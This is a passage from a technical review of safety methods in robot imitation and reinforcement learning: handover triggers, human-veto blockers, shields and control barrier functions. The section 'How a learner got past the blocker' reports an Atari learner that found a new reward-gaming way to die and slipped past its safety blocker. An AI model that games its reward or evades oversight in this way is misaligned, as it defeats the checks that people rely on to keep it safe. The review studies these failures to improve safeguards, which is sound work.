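The SafeDAgger algorithm, introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, treats a state as safe if the learner would steer almost as the demonstrator would:

‖π(s) − π*(s)‖² ≤ τ.

Asking the demonstrator at every step would save no labour, so a second network, the safety classifier, learns to predict whether the learner's action will differ from the demonstrator's by more than a threshold τ. When it predicts this, the demonstrator drives. The demonstrator labels only the states from those stretches, which are then added to the training data.

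In a racing simulator, a newly cloned policy drove the test tracks perfectly with this safeguard. The demonstrator, a program that knew the exact position and speed of every nearby car, was in control 7% of the time without traffic and 11% with it. After three rounds of training, the policy could drive the same tracks alone.

The score that defines "safe" compares steering angles and ignores the brake, so a learner that fails to brake for a stopped car still counts as safe if it steers correctly. The threshold, τ = 0.0025, allows a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team chose it so that about a fifth of the first training examples would count as unsafe, which sets how much help the learner gets but is a poor measure of danger.

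The classifier also has trouble learning from its mistakes, because when it wrongly classifies a state as safe, nobody labels that state and the error never enters the data. Its input comes from the learner's own image-processing layers, so if those layers have discarded a detail, such as a new kind of obstacle, the classifier can't detect it either.

### Measuring how much the learner's predictions vary

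Another approach is to estimate the learner's own uncertainty. Menda and colleagues did this in DropoutDAgger using dropout, which switches off a random fraction of a network's units. Running the network N times with different units switched off gives N slightly different actions. If a large enough share of these actions, p, falls within a distance τ of the demonstrator's action, the learner may act, and it carries out the average of the N actions.

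Setting p to zero gives label-only supervision, in which the learner always acts and the demonstrator only labels. If τ is zero, the demonstrator in effect always acts, as in behavioural cloning. In the HalfCheetah test described earlier, with p = 0.6 and τ = 0.3, DropoutDAgger was the only method that let the learner act and still counted as safe. Even a version of SafeDAgger that used the demonstrator's real actions instead of predictions did not count as safe.

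EnsembleDAgger replaces dropout with several separately trained networks. The learner proposes their average action, ā, and the variance of their outputs, σ², measures its doubt. It may act only if

‖ā − π*(s)‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ.

Menda and colleagues added the doubt condition because a learner can match the demonstrator by luck. They showed this on the inverted pendulum by adjusting each condition until both let the learner act in the same number of states. Under the disagreement condition alone, those states were scattered and included dangerous ones where the two policies happened to agree, while under the doubt condition alone they stayed close to the labelled data. The doubt condition was also the rule with no failures in the 180 pendulum rollouts described earlier.

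Both algorithms compare the learner's action with the demonstrator's actual action, so the demonstrator has to choose an action before the machine moves. A program can do this easily, but a human would have to label continuously, with the problems that brings. The doubt condition can work without this comparison, so it is the more practical part of the rule when the demonstrator is human.

However, the learner's doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is, so Menda and colleagues had to assume that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones. This is reasonable if demonstrators keep well away from danger, but Menda and colleagues acknowledge that it fails at bottlenecks, where the task requires the demonstrator to pass close to an unsafe state. If a cart's only route runs along the edge of a drop, the demonstrations will include many states near the edge, and the learner will have little doubt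 there.

### Five networks that agree and are wrong

A more basic problem is that the score has to work in states that the networks producing it were not trained on. Suppose a cart has learned to follow a white line. Five networks each propose a steering value, from −1 for hard left to 1 for hard right. The engineers let the learner act if the variance is at most 0.01 and the squared disagreement is at most 0.04.

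| Situation | Five proposals | Average | Right action | Variance | Squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary track | 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Glare hides the line | −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Line leads over the drop | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.0002 | 0.81 |

In the glare, the five proposals differ widely, and their average is right only by chance. The disagreement condition would let the learner act, but the doubt condition correctly hands over control.

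The doubt condition fails where the line leads over the drop. In every demonstration the line ran down the middle of the track, so all five networks learned to follow it, and they follow it here too. Their variance is the same as on the ordinary track, so no choice of χ can separate the two situations. A sixth network trained on the same data would probably make the same mistake.

The disagreement condition would catch the error only if the demonstrator's real action were available. A classifier that predicts disagreement, like the one in SafeDAgger, is trained on the same demonstrations, so it may well predict no disagreement.

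Ensembles often disagree in unfamiliar states. In the pendulum experiment, disagreement grew steadily with distance from the labelled data. But a pendulum's state is only two numbers, and a camera image has thousands of pixels, so a new situation can resemble an old one in many more ways.

### How well a doubt threshold predicts crashes

EnsembleDAgger did not include a method for choosing its thresholds. Kelly and colleagues proposed one in HG-DAgger. They recorded the doubt of the learner's ensemble each time the human took over, then set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values, because the learner at those later takeovers is most like the final one.

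They tested it in simulation by starting the finished policy from states on either side of the threshold, all within the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds.

| Start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Doubt above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Collisions were about 12 times as frequent, and road departures about 20 times, when the policy started outside the region marked safe. This is good evidence that doubt helps predict danger, but weaker evidence for using doubt as an alarm, since the policy still hit something about every 1.6 km when it started inside the "safe" region. The restricted starting range also kept the test fairly close to situations the learner knew, where an ensemble is most likely to be informative.

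On maps of the road around the test car, raising the threshold by a fairly small factor marked dangerous areas as safe, and lowering it marked safe areas as dangerous. The learned threshold was close to the best possible on 40 random obstacle layouts. But Kelly and colleagues used it to evaluate the finished policy and left automatic handover for future work. It might trigger a handover too late, because it is an average of the doubts at takeover, and in some cases the human had already decided to step in before doubt reached that average.

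### Two thresholds to stop rapid switching

With a single threshold, a score that hovers around it can pass control back and forth every few steps. A person then has to keep dropping other work and getting their bearings. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, describe the human's burden as

B = L · C + D,

where C is the number of switches, L is the time each one costs, and D is the number of actions the human takes. Ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 switches, and two interventions of ten actions each involve only four. The human acts 20 times either way, but if a switch costs as much time as ten actions, the burden is 220 in the first case and 60 in the second.

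LazyDAgger hands control to the human when the predicted disagreement between human and learner rises above a high threshold, and takes it back only when disagreement falls below a lower one. This is called hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid constantly turning the heating on and off. While the human is in control, the system measures disagreement instead of predicting it, by comparing the human's action with what the learner would have done. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the human's actions, as DART does, to collect a wider range of recoveries.

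On three simulated walking and running robots, with a trained program as the demonstrator, LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on average and 88% fewer demonstrator actions than DAgger, with similar final performance. On a physical robot that handled fabric, it again needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues assume that the task can pause while control changes hands, so their results provide little evidence about machines that have to keep moving.

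### Novelty, risk and a budget

The same group addressed the bottleneck problem a few months later. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, give the example of a robot that moves an eating utensil close to someone's mouth. The state may be entirely familiar, but it leaves little room for error. They therefore hand over if either of two scores is too high. Novelty is the variance of five networks' outputs, as in EnsembleDAgger. Risk is

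Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q̂(s, a),

where Q̂ is a learned estimate of the probability that the learner will complete the task if it takes action a in state s. The system returns control to the learner once the estimated risk is low and the learner's proposals again resemble the human's actions.

The user chooses how often the learner should ask for help, such as in 1% of steps, and the system sets each handover threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores in states the learner has visited. This makes the workload predictable. But a 1% target produces roughly as many alarms for a poor learner as for a good one, even though the poor learner needs far more help.

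In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, a person supervised one robot with each method. The table shows how often the robot and human together completed the task during training, and how often the finished policy completed it alone.

| Method | Who decides when the human acts | Success during training | Finished policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The human | 83 of 83 | 57 of 100 |
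| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 76 of 86 | 73 of 100 |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement | 48 of 73 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | Disagreement, with two thresholds | 37 of 67 | 48 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best policy, but only the human who watched throughout avoided every failure during training. A failure here meant not finishing the task within 175 actions, so nothing broke. Every automatic trigger allowed several failures, though, which would have meant several lost robots if the failures had been falls.

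The comparison changed when ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. With the automatic triggers, they also played a memory game between alarms. With HG-DAgger, they only watched the robots. ThriftyDAgger's robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger. An automatic trigger may therefore work better than a person with too many robots to watch, even if it works worse than a careful observer.

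Training the risk score also creates a safety problem, because the system needs examples of failure to learn which states lead to it. In the ring task, Hoque and colleagues collected this data by letting the learner run ten test episodes every 2,000 steps. On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, they ran five every 500 steps. A failed cable routing is harmless, but the same procedure would be dangerous for the cart near the drop. The researchers also warn that the risk estimate is reliable only near the states it was trained on, so they combine it with novelty.

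### Drawing a tube around the demonstrator

Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, avoid asking the learner's networks how confident they are. Before training starts, they compute a reach-tube, which is a series of regions, one per time step, that should contain the states the demonstrator visits. Each region is an ellipsoid with a centre c_t, a radius r_t and a matrix A_t that describes its shape. The system hands over when

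‖A_t(s_t − c_t)‖ > β₊ · r_t

and gives control back when the distance falls below a smaller multiple of the radius, β₋ · r_t. With β₊ = 0.8 and β₋ = 0.5, for example, the alarm comes before the learner has left the tube.

This would help in some of the states where an ensemble is confidently wrong. A cart that follows a line away from its usual route leaves the tube, whatever its five networks output. The tube can't help if the demonstrator's own route passes close to the drop, but engineers can check the tube against known unsafe regions beforehand.

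The method needed fewer switches than LazyDAgger before the learner could do the task alone, but its finished policies did worse on two of four simulated robots.

| Simulated robot | Switches, LazyDAgger | Switches, TubeDAgger | Final reward, LazyDAgger | Final reward, TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 242 | 187 | 8,013 | 7,740 |
| HalfCheetah | 536 | 84 | 10,197 | 9,135 |
| Double pendulum | 2,327 | 0 | 8,651 | 9,360 |
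| Pendulum | 1,426 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An appendix to the paper gives different counts, such as 10 switches for the ant instead of 187, though TubeDAgger still needs fewer than LazyDAgger. Neither set of counts measures safety, because a system that misses alarms also switches less often.

Lemmel and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the method needs no tuning for each task. On HalfCheetah, raising the thresholds from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.9 and 1 reduced the average reward from about 7,300 to below zero. A narrow tube leaves the demonstrator in control so much that training amounts to cloning, while a wide one gives the learner too few corrections.

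Computing the tube also demands a lot of the demonstrator. It requires batches of rollouts from specific starting states, 512 per batch in these experiments, until the software reaches the required confidence (here 80%). A trained program supplied these rollouts. To choose the right ellipsoid, the system also has to know how far into the task the robot is, which would be difficult when a person's pace varies.

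### Calibrated handover on real robots

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) tested handover with a human operator on a pair of real robot arms. Their learner plans a chunk of actions at a time. Before it acts, the system searches its training data for moments when the cameras saw something similar and checks whether the planned movement resembles what the robot did in those moments. If, on two checks in a row, the view is too unfamiliar or the movement too unusual, it hands control to the operator.

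Tang and Zhi set the thresholds using six successful demonstrations that the learner did not train on. They set each of the two limits for switching to the human so that 5% of the scores from these demonstrations would fall outside it. For switching back, they used a stricter 30%, so the learner has to look clearly competent before it regains control.

With automatic switching, average success over seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box, rose from 31% to 80% after two rounds of corrections. It reached 69% when the operator decided when to switch. Automatic switching also took less of the operator's time, with 123 seconds of control per task compared with 180. Tang and Zhi suggest that people keep control after the problem is over, which fills the data with situations the learner can already handle.

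They also measured both missed alarms and false alarms, which few studies do. In ten runs they moved a box by 5 cm so that the robot would fail to grasp its lid, and in ten others they left it alone. They compared their method with LazyDAgger and with a novelty score from *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024). That score is the error of a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar states. The error is high in unfamiliar states, and in these tests the alarm sounded when it exceeded twice its average on the training data.

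| Trigger | Failures that raised an alarm | Undisturbed runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 80% |
| Random network distillation | 80% | 90% |
| AutoIntervene without the camera check | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows a real case of confident error. The robot reached smoothly for where the lid used to be, and because the movement looked like a good one from training, a check on movements alone missed every failure. AutoIntervene avoided this problem because it also used a different source of evidence.

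These results are encouraging, but ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%. An alarm also counted as successful if it came within three seconds after the failed grasp. That delay is acceptable when the robot can try again, but an alarm that late can't prevent an irreversible failure, such as a cart going over an edge.

### What it would take to bound missed alarms

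AutoIntervene calibrates its alarm on successful demonstrations, which limits how often good behaviour triggers it. Those demonstrations contain no bad behaviour, so the calibration cannot measure or limit how often the alarm misses bad behaviour.

Engineers could limit missed alarms with conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a known error rate. They would need recorded scores from n situations where the learner needed help, and would set the threshold so that even the lowest of these scores triggers an alarm. If the next such situation comes from the same distribution, the chance that it scores below all of them and triggers no alarm is at most 1/(n + 1).

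The supervisor had to catch 99.5% of would-be falls to bring the chance of losing the cart near the drop down to 1%. An automatic alarm would have to match that rate, and guaranteeing it in this way would take 199 recorded near-falls. After retraining, the old recordings may no longer represent the learner's mistakes, because the new learner makes different ones. If the score is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold is so low that the alarm sounds nearly all the time. Help-seeking rules with formal proofs need other assumptions to avoid these problems.

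False alarms also matter because they lead engineers to set higher thresholds. If a system checks its score five times a second and 1% of the checks on safe states give a false alarm, the human gets up to 180 interruptions an hour. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces the number of false alarms but delays the real ones.

### Who answers the alarm

Even a correct alarm only helps if someone can respond in time. A supervisor who was busy with something else will usually take longer to respond than one who was already watching. Most of the experiments avoided this problem.

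| Method | Who took control in the experiments | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger, DropoutDAgger, EnsembleDAgger, TubeDAgger | A program | No delay |
| LazyDAgger (simulated robots) | A program | No delay, though the method allows a pause |
| ThriftyDAgger (simulated ring task) | People | The simulation paused, or robots waited their turn |
| AutoIntervene | A person at a matching pair of control arms | The arms followed the operator's arms |

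An earlier warning would help. In one extra run, the SafeDAgger team trained the classifier to predict disagreement one second ahead and saw a similar trend. But a program took control in that run too, so it doesn't show whether one second is enough for a person.

Another solution is to let software handle most alarms and keep the human in reserve. *UniIntervene++* (2026) does this for robots trained by reinforcement learning. A scheduling program chooses among three controllers: the learner, a routine that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a scripted program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler learns from experience which choice works best. It also periodically makes the learner work unassisted, because the learner's progress is hard to judge when the reliable helpers keep taking over. A human can override all three controllers.

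Across five real tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 90% of tests, and the human controlled the robot for only 0.77% of training steps. With HIL-SERL, where the operator decides when to step in, policies succeeded in 84% of tests and the human controlled the robot for 54% of steps. The robot still received help in 56% of steps, about as often as with HIL-SERL, but software provided nearly all of it. The method depends on a script that can already do much of the task, and success fell to zero on both tasks where the team tried removing it.

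The human took over mostly in early training, when the learner was most likely to enter an unsafe state. In 131 minutes of training on a ring-transfer task, the human was in control for about 24 seconds. But someone still had to be ready to take over, so handover left the vigilance problem it was meant to solve.

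## Blocking dangerous actions before they are carried out

Blocking replaces a dangerous action before the machine carries it out, whereas takeover and handover give the human control after the learner has started to go wrong. A person can check the actions at first, and a classifier trained on that person's vetoes, called a blocker, can check them later. Alternatively, engineers can use a shield, or safety filter, which uses a model of the machine to predict where an action could lead. The learner keeps control the rest of the time, so it still reaches states that the demonstrations missed, and a supervisor can label them.

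### Training a blocker on human vetoes

The scheme that Saunders and colleagues tested on Atari games runs as follows.

1. A new reinforcement learner starts to play, with the game slowed down so that a human can judge every action in time.
2. The human lets each proposed action through or replaces it with a safe one. The learner gets a penalty for each replaced action.
3. The system stores every state and proposed action, and whether the human blocked it.
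4. After about four and a half hours, the team pauses the game and trains a neural network to predict the vetoes.
5. The team sets the network's threshold low enough to block far too much, then raises it until the learner can make progress.
6. The human leaves, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours while the network checks every action.

Two members of the team did the watching. Learners with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

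| Game | Event that counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets too close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

The death rate in Road Runner fell fifty-fold, but one death every 10,000 frames still adds up to 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames of training.

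These catastrophes were also easy to prevent with a veto. In all three games, a different action just before the event prevents it, so the human needs no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong is harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The cart near the drop also needs an early veto, because its fall becomes unavoidable before it looks about to happen.

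### Why the blocker has to stay on

Saunders and colleagues also tried replacing blocking with penalties partway through training. A human blocked catastrophes at first. After that, the learner could cause them but received a large penalty for each one. In Pong, the penalty was bigger than anything the learner could earn in a game. This learner caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but it never stopped causing them.

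In Pong, a learner with a blocker kept attempting the forbidden move because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old lesson while it learns new ones. Even after mastering the game, it attempted the move about once in 80 games. The probability it gave to the move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts ended only when the researchers stopped training the network and made it always choose the action it rated most probable.

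DAgger retrains on all its old data in every round, which should protect an imitation learner from the worst of this. But the experiment is still a good reason not to switch off a blocker just because the learner has behaved well for a while.

### How a learner got past the blocker

In Road Runner, a learner can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by moving on to the harder second level. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to kill it. The blocker presumably failed to stop this because the position looked different from the usual ones. The death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight.

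The team then checked the blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and retrained the blocker. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so a modest number of labeling errors had evidently caused most of the earlier deaths.

The Pong blocker was much more robust. It stopped every attempt by several other learners to enter the forbidden zone, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering it. This catastrophe depends only on the paddle's height, so there are few ways to cause it that the blocker would miss.

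An imitation learner is not trained to maximise a reward, so it would not search for gaps in the classifier in this way. It could still reach one by accident, because a classifier trained on past vetoes is least reliable in states it has not seen. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the human oversee the learner again for further periods as its behaviour changes.

### How much human time a blocker needs

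Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time the human needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so

C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The new learner attempted catastrophes often, which kept ρ small. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the team had started with a learner that careful, collecting the same 120 examples to teach the classifier where the bottom of the screen is would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or more than 300 eight-hour working days.

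This is awkward for imitation learning, which usually starts from a policy already trained on demonstrations. A better policy needs fewer vetoes, so it takes longer to collect enough of them to train a blocker. With the cart near the drop, a human who vetoed every action that would have caused a fall would collect only about two examples in all 20 iterations.

The human has to watch for even longer when some situations are rare. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, which would take a human at least a year to watch.

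Saunders and colleagues propose several ways to save time. A learner that seeks out catastrophes, perhaps after practising in a simulator, would lower ρ. The human could also rest while the learner is far from danger, but the system would have to call them back every time danger approached. If the task can wait, the system could delay any unfamiliar action until a human has time to judge it.

### Shields built from a specification

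A shield does not need examples of catastrophes, because engineers specify in advance what must never happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order in which events may occur, to express these rules.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. It must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The learner decides when to open the valve and tries to save energy. The engineers know only that 1 to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and that 0 to 1 litre a second flows out.

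The software treats controlling the valve as a game against an opponent who picks the worst flows the model allows. It finds every situation from which the valve can be controlled without ever breaking the rules, whatever the opponent does. The shield then permits only actions that lead to another such situation.

Opening the valve at 93 litres adds at most 6 litres in three seconds, so the level stays at or below 99. At 94 litres the level could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3. Both limits are calculated, so nobody has to judge by eye when it would be too late to act.

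A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice before it is carried out. Checking the choice also works with a policy that was already trained without the shield. In a driving simulation, a shielded learner never hit a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

The shields in these experiments took two seconds or less to compute. But Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the computation grows exponentially with the number of separate states. The method therefore suits a tank with a hundred possible fill levels far better than a robot arm with a camera.

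### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a safety margin h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, give the general form of the condition an action must meet. In its simplest version, it is

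dh/dt ≥ −α · h,

where dh/dt is how fast the margin changes and α is a constant rate. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the learner's action u₀ breaks this condition, the filter replaces it with the action u that meets the condition and makes ‖u − u₀‖² as small as possible.

Suppose a cart is 2 metres from an edge, h is the distance to the edge, and α is 0.5 per second. The cart may then approach at no more than 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 metre per second. If the learner commands 1.5 metres per second towards the edge, the filter reduces this to 1.0. It would let a command of 0.8 through unchanged. At 1 metre from the edge the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at 10 centimetres it is 5 centimetres per second. Even if the learner keeps pushing towards the edge, a cart that starts 2 metres away is still 16 centimetres from the edge after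 five seconds and never reaches it.

This assumes that the cart can change speed instantly. If its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, a cart already moving at 1.5 metres per second needs one second to get back under the limit. By then it is 1 metre from the edge. At 2.5 metres per second it would need more than 3 metres to stop, so it would go over the edge whatever the filter did. A filter for a real cart therefore has to include speed in its margin.

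*Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions* (Yaghoubi, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2020) extends the method to cases like this, where a command affects the margin only indirectly. It also requires the condition to hold under the worst disturbance the model allows. If wind could push the cart towards the edge at up to 0.1 metres per second, the highest permitted command at 2 metres would fall from 1.0 to 0.9.

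Finding a suitable h is hard for complicated machines, particularly around moving obstacles. A predictive safety filter simulates ahead instead. It allows an action only if it can find further actions that bring the machine to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still. If the search fails, the machine follows the last plan that passed the check.

### Running DAgger behind a shield

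*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) combines such a filter with DAgger on a physical racing car. Of these studies, it is the closest to label-only supervision with a safety backup. The partly trained network drove while the filter corrected unsafe actions, and the filter also protected the car as it stopped for retraining. The filter intervened at several places on the track in the first round, but made almost no major interventions by the fifth. The evidence is plotted laps rather than a count of failures, but it shows that a learner can collect its own training states on real hardware without a human ready to take the controls.

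A shield also improves DAgger's theoretical guarantee. A correct shield stops the worst actions from reaching the machine, so if the demonstrator's own actions pass the shield, only the permitted mistakes count towards recoverability, u. On a track beside a cliff, this could reduce u from nearly the penalty for a whole rollout to the penalty for a short detour. The improved bound applies only to the learner and the shield together, because the learner visited the training states with the shield in place.

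### Learning the barrier from demonstrations

Engineers often choose imitation learning because they have no good model or written rules, which a shield needs. Several recent projects try to extract a safety margin from the demonstrations.

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to give positive margins to states the demonstrator visited and negative margins to states the learner visited. The training also encourages the network to behave like a barrier function. Nobody has to label anything as safe or unsafe. The team trained robots this way in a simulator and then tested them among real obstacles.

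| Method | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Direct policy, no barrier | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Direct policy, learned barrier | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Planner, no barrier | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Planner, learned barrier | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The planner's result is more useful, since a robot that reaches its goal once in 20 attempts can avoid obstacles by making little progress. Twenty runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The barrier does not make training safe, because the learner has to visit bad states before the network can learn to reject them. Collisions kept accumulating in the simulator, though more slowly with some settings than with others. The method also treats all the learner's early states as unsafe, including harmless ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that it can become too cautious when the demonstrations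 show only a few of the valid ways to do a task.

In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) define a safe region without letting the learner act. They generate the image a robot's camera would see from each of many positions near the demonstrations. A position counts as safe if the goal is in view and the image is familiar to the policy's vision system. A filter then keeps the arm inside this region. With one type of policy on a real robot in an uncluttered scene, this raised the success rate from about 60% to about 86%.

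In that study, "safe" means the policy is likely to complete its task. The margin contains no term for hitting a person or breaking something, so it is closer to a threshold for doubt about task success, with a built-in way to recover, than to a safeguard against catastrophe.

Some hazards are also hard to express as distances. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter for stopping a robot from spilling an open bag of sweets. The team trained one policy on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. Those demonstrations looked successful, but copying them with an open bag could spill the sweets. The same filter could guard both weak and strong policies, and it did not override the strong one unnecessarily.

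### Corrections can lead to unseen states

A filter that steers a robot away from danger may also steer it away from the demonstrations. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) measured this in three simulated tasks with a ball moving across a table. The robot learned each task from 200 human demonstrations, all recorded without a safety filter.

| Controller | Lifting a block | Moving a can | Fitting a square part | Average success |
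|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Braking on the planned path | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The barrier function pushed the arm off its path to avoid the ball, and the policy then rarely finished the task. Römer and colleagues' own filter changes only the robot's speed. It checks whether the robot could still stop in time if the ball moved in the worst way the model allows. If not, it brakes along the path the policy planned. They also left speed out of the policy's inputs so that a slow or stationary robot would not be unfamiliar to the policy.

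Their safety guarantee is attractive for robot arms that work near people, and the team also tested the filter on real tasks such as feeding someone with a fork. But the method suits only machines that can stop safely.

These results concern policies that have already been trained. During DAgger, a supervisor could label the states that the filter's corrections lead to, so the learner would gradually learn how to act in them. This is a reason to train with the same filter that will be used later.

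### Which action becomes the label

When a shield changes an action, designers must choose which version the system learns from. Krasowski and colleagues describe four options for reinforcement learning. The system can learn from the action it proposed and the reward that followed, from the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from that reward, from the safe action that the machine carried out, or from both the penalised proposal and the safe action. In their tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, adding a penalty improved training. Replacing unsafe actions outright also worked better on average than moving them to the nearest safe value.

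Imitation learning adds another candidate, the supervisor's label. Suppose the cart is 2 metres from the edge, and the supervisor would back away.

| Recorded label | Command | What the learner copies |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's proposal | 1.5 m/s towards the edge | Its own mistake |
| Shield's correction | 1.0 m/s towards the edge | The fastest approach the shield allows |
| Supervisor's choice | 0.5 m/s away from the edge | The way back to safety |

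A barrier filter replaces a blocked action with the nearest permitted one, which can be a poor way to do the task. A learner trained on those corrections might spend much of its time at the filter's limit. DAgger normally stores the demonstrator's choice instead, which avoids this problem.

Human labels can be unsafe too, for instance when a pilot turns too far. Yaghoubi and colleagues avoid this by using a program with a built-in barrier as the demonstrator, so every label in their version of DAgger meets the safety condition. With a human demonstrator, engineers could pass each label through the shield before storing it. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach with a fixed dataset, alternating between training the policy on the task and moving its actions towards the nearest safe ones. The paper tests this method on simulated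 and racing problems.

Takeover methods need extra care when combined with a shield. If the shield slows the cart near the edge without the supervisor knowing, the supervisor sees reasonable driving and has no reason to intervene. A method that copies whatever the supervisor leaves alone would then learn from the shield's corrections, or even from the dangerous actions they replaced. Showing the supervisor each correction would help.

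### Learners that come to rely on the shield

A learner trained with a shield may never find out what the shield prevents. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that if the learner proposes an unsafe action and receives the reward for the safe action that replaced it, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. Penalties discourage unsafe proposals but don't guarantee that the final policy never makes them. With or without penalties, the shield has to stay on after training.

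*Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) shows that a robot trained with a safety filter can fail to learn to avoid the danger itself. A simulated robot was trained by reinforcement learning to reach a goal in a small arena with one obstacle, while a barrier filter overrode its actions near the obstacle. It learned to reach the goal from anywhere with the filter on, but when the filter was off it drove straight through the obstacle, both in simulation and on a real four-wheeled robot. The learner had assigned a high value to positions inside the obstacle because it had never experienced a collision there.

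Another version mixed the filter's action with the learner's and gradually reduced the filter's share to zero. This policy first learned to reach the goal. As the filter's share shrank, it hit the obstacle, and it learned from these collisions to avoid the obstacle and to recover after hitting it, skills it kept with the filter off. DAgger faces the same tradeoff with β, and it is acceptable only where collisions are harmless, as they were in the simulator.

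*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) traces the problem to treating the shield as part of the environment. Training then optimises the policy for use with the shield, and the policy may be unsafe without it. Engineers can instead treat the shield as part of the policy, so that training optimises the safe combination of the two.

Imitation learners probably depend on shields less than reinforcement learners do, because the supervisor still labels a state near the edge "back away", even if the shield would have prevented a fall. This may be why the racing car needed so few interventions by the fifth round. But a shielded learner never visits states beyond the shield's limit, so it gets no labels there. If engineers remove the shield and the learner goes past that limit, it will be in a state it was never trained on.

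Cosner and colleagues prove that a learner can stay safe without a filter under strict conditions. It has to copy a demonstrator whose own barrier includes a reserve for errors. The data must also include states close to every part of the safety boundary. If M is the learner's largest error in those recorded states, L is how sharply its actions can change from one state to another, and r is the greatest distance to a recorded state near the boundary, the machine can overstep the boundary by at most

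(L · r + M)² / (2φα).

The overstep is measured in units of h, and φ describes how cautious the demonstrator's barrier is. Halving the combined error L · r + M cuts the possible overstep to a quarter. Engineers can then place the boundary short of the real danger by the size of the possible overstep.

The team showed this on a simulated pendulum and a simulated car, both controlled from images. With a physical machine, collecting data along the whole boundary could be expensive or dangerous, so leaving the shield on will often be easier.

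### Hazards the model leaves out

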